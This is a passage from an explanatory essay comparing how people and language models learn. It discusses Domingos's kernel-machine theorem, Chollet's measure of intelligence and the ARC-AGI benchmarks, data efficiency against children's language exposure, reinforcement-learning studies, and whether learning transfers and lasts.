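Pedro Domingos gave a mathematical argument in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that a trained network's predictions are approximately weighted sums over its training examples. A kernel machine is a program that compares a new case with every stored example and adds up their contributions, weighted by similarity, much as the exemplar formula does for berries. If networks are kernel machines, they may seem only to match new cases to old ones, which would make the distinctions above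 unnecessary.

The theorem says that, for a new input *x*, a model trained by gradient descent (the usual step-by-step adjustment of the weights) gives the output

*y* = Σ *aᵢ* K(*x*, *xᵢ*) + *b*.

The sum covers all the training examples *xᵢ*. K(*x*, *xᵢ*) is the similarity between the new input and an example, *aᵢ* is that example's weight, and *b* is the untrained network's output for *x*. Two inputs count as similar if the same small changes to the network would have moved both outputs in the same direction. K is the product of the gradients of the two outputs, as in the influence example, added up over the whole of training. The weight *aᵢ* reflects how much the output for that example still needed correcting as training went on.

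The result is exact only if the training steps are infinitely small, so it is an approximation for real training. It also requires the output and the measure of error to change smoothly. Under these conditions, it holds for a network of any design, because each training step changes the weights by a sum of contributions from the examples, and the trained network is the total of all those steps.

The main objection to reading this as lookup is that the network learns what counts as similar. In most kernel machines, someone chooses the similarity measure K before training, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains. In Domingos's theorem, K depends on how the network's weights change as it learns. The example weights *aᵢ* also depend on the new input, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed. Most of what the network has learned may therefore lie in the similarity measure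 rather than in the list of examples.

Even a very simple model shows how little this similarity need resemble likeness. Suppose a model predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a single weight, which starts at 0. It learns from two rides, one of 1 kilometre for 3 euros and one of 2 kilometres for 6 euros. Gradient descent makes the weight 3. For this model, the similarity between two rides is one distance multiplied by the other, and the two examples get weights of 0.6 and 1.2. The predicted fare for a 100-kilometre ride is then

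0.6 × (100 × 1) + 1.2 × (100 × 2) = 60 + 240 = 300 euros.

The prediction is a weighted sum over two examples, as the theorem says, and it is correct even for a 100-kilometre ride, which is fifty times longer than any in the training data. A similarity measure that fell off as rides became less alike, as in the exemplar formula, would make both examples almost irrelevant, because a 100-kilometre ride isn't much like a 2-kilometre one.

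The theorem would hold both for a network that learned to add by rotation and for one that stored a table. To determine which of these a given network does, researchers still have to examine the similarity measure or the mechanism itself.

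## How much experience people and models need to learn something new

The taxi fare model learned its rule from two rides, but only because its designer had already decided that a fare is the distance multiplied by some number. A learner with less built in would have needed more rides. So to compare how efficiently people and language models learn, we have to consider what each started with as well as what each has seen since.

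### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, regards a language model as a store of small programs. He considers it a kind of memorisation when a model solves ax + b = c by putting new numbers into a stored solution, because the program came from memory. A model can also blend its stored programs, which lets it handle cases close to its training data. Chollet contrasts this with building a new program from known parts, as a pupil who knew only basic arithmetic would have to do to solve such equations. He held that language models can't do this by themselves, but could be part of a larger search process that does.

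The inventive pupil also starts from remembered operations, so the two pupils may differ only in the size of the pieces they remember.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is the average, over many tasks, of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

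The difficulty of generalising is the part of the solution that the learner can't get from the simplest rule that fits its training. This difficulty is zero for a machine that already stores the answers, so the machine scores zero for intelligence however well it performs. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a game, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, their totals of knowledge and experience are 20 and 1,000, so the faster learner scores 50 times as high.

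Nobody can measure these units for a person or a large model, so Chollet designed puzzles that need little prior knowledge. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, based on ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects and symmetry.

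*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that a typical ARC puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The Foundation suspects that practice explains some of this progress. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. In one of the Foundation's tests, Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its colours. Gemini 3 had evidently seen ARC material in training, though we can't tell from this how many of its answers depended on it.

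A network can also learn from a single puzzle without earlier training. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that training on individual puzzles during the test can outperform pretrained models. One such program, Isaac Liao's CompressARC, starts each puzzle with random weights and solved about 20% of a public ARC-AGI-1 set. That score is modest. Liao had also built a good deal of knowledge about grids into the network, so in Chollet's formula he had replaced experience with prior knowledge.

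### From below 1% to almost 100% in six months

In March 2026, the Foundation replaced the puzzles with small games. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a coloured grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a player who blindly tries everything scores badly. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score.

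To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions had 1,000 lines each, for example, a joint program of 1,000 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too similar.

People could solve every game, although not every participant did. The best models scored below 1% at first, but that changed quickly.

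| Date in 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best model at release | standard | about 0.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

The last two rows differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote, while the other also kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compressed long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with these features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

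A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also do badly, so comparing models with people on the standard harness may be unfair to the models. Chollet told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are acceptable if they are open to all users and weren't developed for the test. Since memory alone accounted for most of the difference, the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is a difference of degree.

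*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. ARC Prize had expected this efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that Astra, with its memory features, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The comparison slightly overstates people's efficiency, because it leaves out players who didn't finish a level. So Astra needs no more experience than people do to learn a new game of this kind.

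But counting actions leaves out what a player learned before the game began. Anthropic hasn't explained how Opus 5 improved so much, and The Decoder considers training on targeted data a plausible cause. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, its total in Chollet's formula would be very large and its efficiency low. The human players also had years of experience, often with video games, so we can't calculate either score.

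The result counts against the claim that language models can only retrieve or blend stored programs, because Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. Chollet could reply that a model that reasons in text is already doing the kind of search he allowed for. If so, his claim about language models by themselves may still be true, but it no longer applies to the systems people use.

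Gary Marcus, who ran the experiments with infants and ABA patterns, has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he takes Astra's notes as support for this view but says that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), so GPT-6 Astra's scores may understate what OpenAI's current models can do.

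### Words heard and words read

Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) recorded 329 American families and estimated that a young child hears about 12,000 adult words a day. At that rate, a ten-year-old has heard about 44 million words. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, which makes roughly 27 trillion words. The ratio is

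27,000,000,000,000 / 44,000,000 ≈ 610,000.

A child would need about six million years to hear as much language as Qwen3 was trained on. This estimate is rough, because some children hear several times as many words as others, and Qwen3's training data included computer code and many languages. But a better estimate could hardly close a gap this large.

A model learns far more subjects than a child does, but that explains only part of the gap. If a thousandth of Qwen3's training text covered everything a ten-year-old knows, that would still be 27 billion words, or about 600 times what the child has heard.

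Another reply is that children learn from their senses as well as from words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest models. But much of this data is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman also documented in 1985 that children born blind learn to speak, so a child doesn't need all this visual data to learn language from relatively few words.

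Evolution may have supplied some of the missing experience. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, with four possibilities for each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. Qwen3's training text probably took up more than 100 terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have given children a comparable store of facts, but it could have given them a better way to learn, which might take far less space to specify.

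Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, about what a child might have heard by their early teens. On the organisers' tests, which concentrated on grammar and understanding sentences, the best entries in the first round outscored some models trained on trillions of words. But these entries went through the same text many times, and in the second round models trained with more computing generally did better. Scores on basic knowledge of the world were much weaker.

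Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used even less data. They trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These studies show that networks can learn some grammar and word meanings from amounts of language a child might encounter, but not that a network could acquire a teenager's knowledge and reasoning in the same way.

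### Whether a larger model would need less text

A gap in data would be a difference of amount if a large enough model could learn from as little text as a child. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) provided a way to estimate this. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the average error per token,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937.

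If the model had infinitely many weights, the middle term would disappear, but the term for data would remain. To match Chinchilla's error, this infinite model would still need about 320 billion tokens, or 240 billion words. That is less than a quarter of what Chinchilla used, but more than 5,000 times what a ten-year-old has heard. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the numbers in the formula, but the corrected formula leads to much the same conclusion.

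This suggests that the gap comes partly from the training method and that no increase in model size would remove it. But this conclusion extends the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, most of which saw each text only once. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford found that repeating the data and combining several models could, with unlimited computing power, cut the amount of data needed to about a fifth, which would still leave a very large gap.

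Low error on internet text is also a strange goal for a child. People are worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, so a child would never reach Chinchilla's error, however much language they encountered. The things children do learn may require less data. The amount of text needed is therefore a plausible difference in kind between how people and present models learn, but the evidence for it is indirect.

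### Learning by trial

Reinforcement learning seems closer to how people practise, because the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose it tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all eight fail about 85% of the time.

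DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on about 5.3 million attempts at problems, in 10,400 rounds of 512. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A student who tried ten problems a day for ten years would make 36,500 attempts, so the model made about 150 times as many. That gap is much smaller than the gap in the number of words models and people learn from, though the student would probably also have teachers.

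People can also learn from a failed attempt by working out which step went wrong, whereas DeepSeek's training mainly scored the final answer. But people can solve problems by trial and error without learning much. Most of the undergraduates Sweller tested solved their number puzzles without noticing that alternating the two moves always worked.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Repeated attempts make a large difference. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

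1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had a single attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and often did better.

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

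After training, the model is much more likely to solve A but can no longer solve B. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it already had, and narrows the range of problems it can solve.

A model can sometimes pass this test by guessing. If an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing will find it at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue's group read some of the written solutions and found correct reasoning for most of the hard problems they checked, so guessing can't explain the whole result. In another 2025 study, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and the advantage of reinforcement learning then persisted over many attempts.

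A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. With enough attempts, the original model would write any proof, so "the solution was already there" has to mean that the model would find it in a realistic number of attempts. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is of little use, so training that makes it appear every time changes what the model can do in practice.

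Other researchers found that reinforcement learning can also add abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) continued it for longer than usual and on more varied tasks. Their model learned to solve some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model also improved on longer combinations, which it had not practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect.

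These results are compatible with Yue's if short training on familiar problems mostly selects among solutions the model could already produce, while longer training or suitable tasks can teach it to combine steps. The model learned those steps in earlier training, but human experts also build on what they know, as the model did in its proof about unit distances. Relying on earlier learning therefore doesn't make a model's learning by trial different in kind from a person's.

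### Whether gains in mathematics transfer

If practice in mathematics taught a model to reason better in general, it should also help the model in other areas. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics improved little in areas such as science questions, coding and planning.

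The researchers then trained models on mathematics alone. Models that learned from their own attempts were better at keeping or improving their other abilities than models that imitated another system's solutions. This held with or without reinforcement learning, so the source of the text seems to matter more than the scoring.

The result resembles the finding that Swedish students remembered more when they worked out their own method for the match problem, but the cause may differ. Imitation changed the models' internal representations and typical output much more than reinforcement learning did. Models that practised on their own text may have done better mainly because training damaged less of what they already knew, not because they understood the mathematics more deeply.

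People also have trouble transferring skills to different tasks. Students who learned to program improved less on other kinds of thinking than on tasks close to programming. We can't say whether people or models transfer more of what they learn without a study that gives both the same practice and tests. But the training method affects how much models transfer, so their failures so far look like a difference in degree rather than in kind.

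### Learning that lasts

A person can sometimes learn a word from a single conversation. In 1997, Lori Markson and Paul Bloom taught three- and four-year-olds that one of several unfamiliar objects was a "koba". Many could still pick it out a month later. But Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson (2008) found that two-year-olds, who could usually work out which object a new word meant, often forgot it within five minutes.

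A model can learn a new word from its prompt as fast as a person can, but it retains the word only while that text is in the prompt. What it learns from further training lasts longer but tends to be narrower. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that required "B is A".

Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), taught people and models the same invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability. Learners judged eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Presley", and found out whether they were right. They later judged every pair, in both directions.

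On average, people needed ten repetitions to pass 90% accuracy on the original statements. Models that had the earlier statements in their prompt needed no more than two, while models that learned by further training needed 35. The further-trained models eventually got every original statement right, but performed at chance when the names were reversed. They scored 73% to 79% overall on the later test, depending on the ranking, compared with 86% to 90% for people. Models using the prompt generalised better than the further-trained ones, but not as well as people.

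Many participants had turned the separate statements into a single ranked list without being told to, and they were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those who hadn't. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, a ranked list in its prompt, its answers were almost perfect. The model could use the list but hadn't made one itself, much like the people in the radiation experiments who used the fortress story only after a hint.

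The comparison favours people in some ways. Han and McClelland excluded 18 of their 72 participants for not learning the statements well enough. Unlike the participants, the further-trained models had no chance to think about the statements between repetitions. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the failure to reorganise information may not apply to newer ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, makes useful summaries of a game without being asked.

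Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of learning. They put new information in a model's prompt, had the model draw out its implications, and added those implications to the training material. The model then generalised better than it did after training on the original text alone. People may do something similar when they think over a conversation afterwards.

This, like the model that edited its own weights, suggests that the lack of lasting learning comes from how companies use models and isn't a difference in kind. But the published demonstrations cover particular sets of tasks, and it is unclear whether a model could keep changing its weights this way for years without losing much of what it had already learned.
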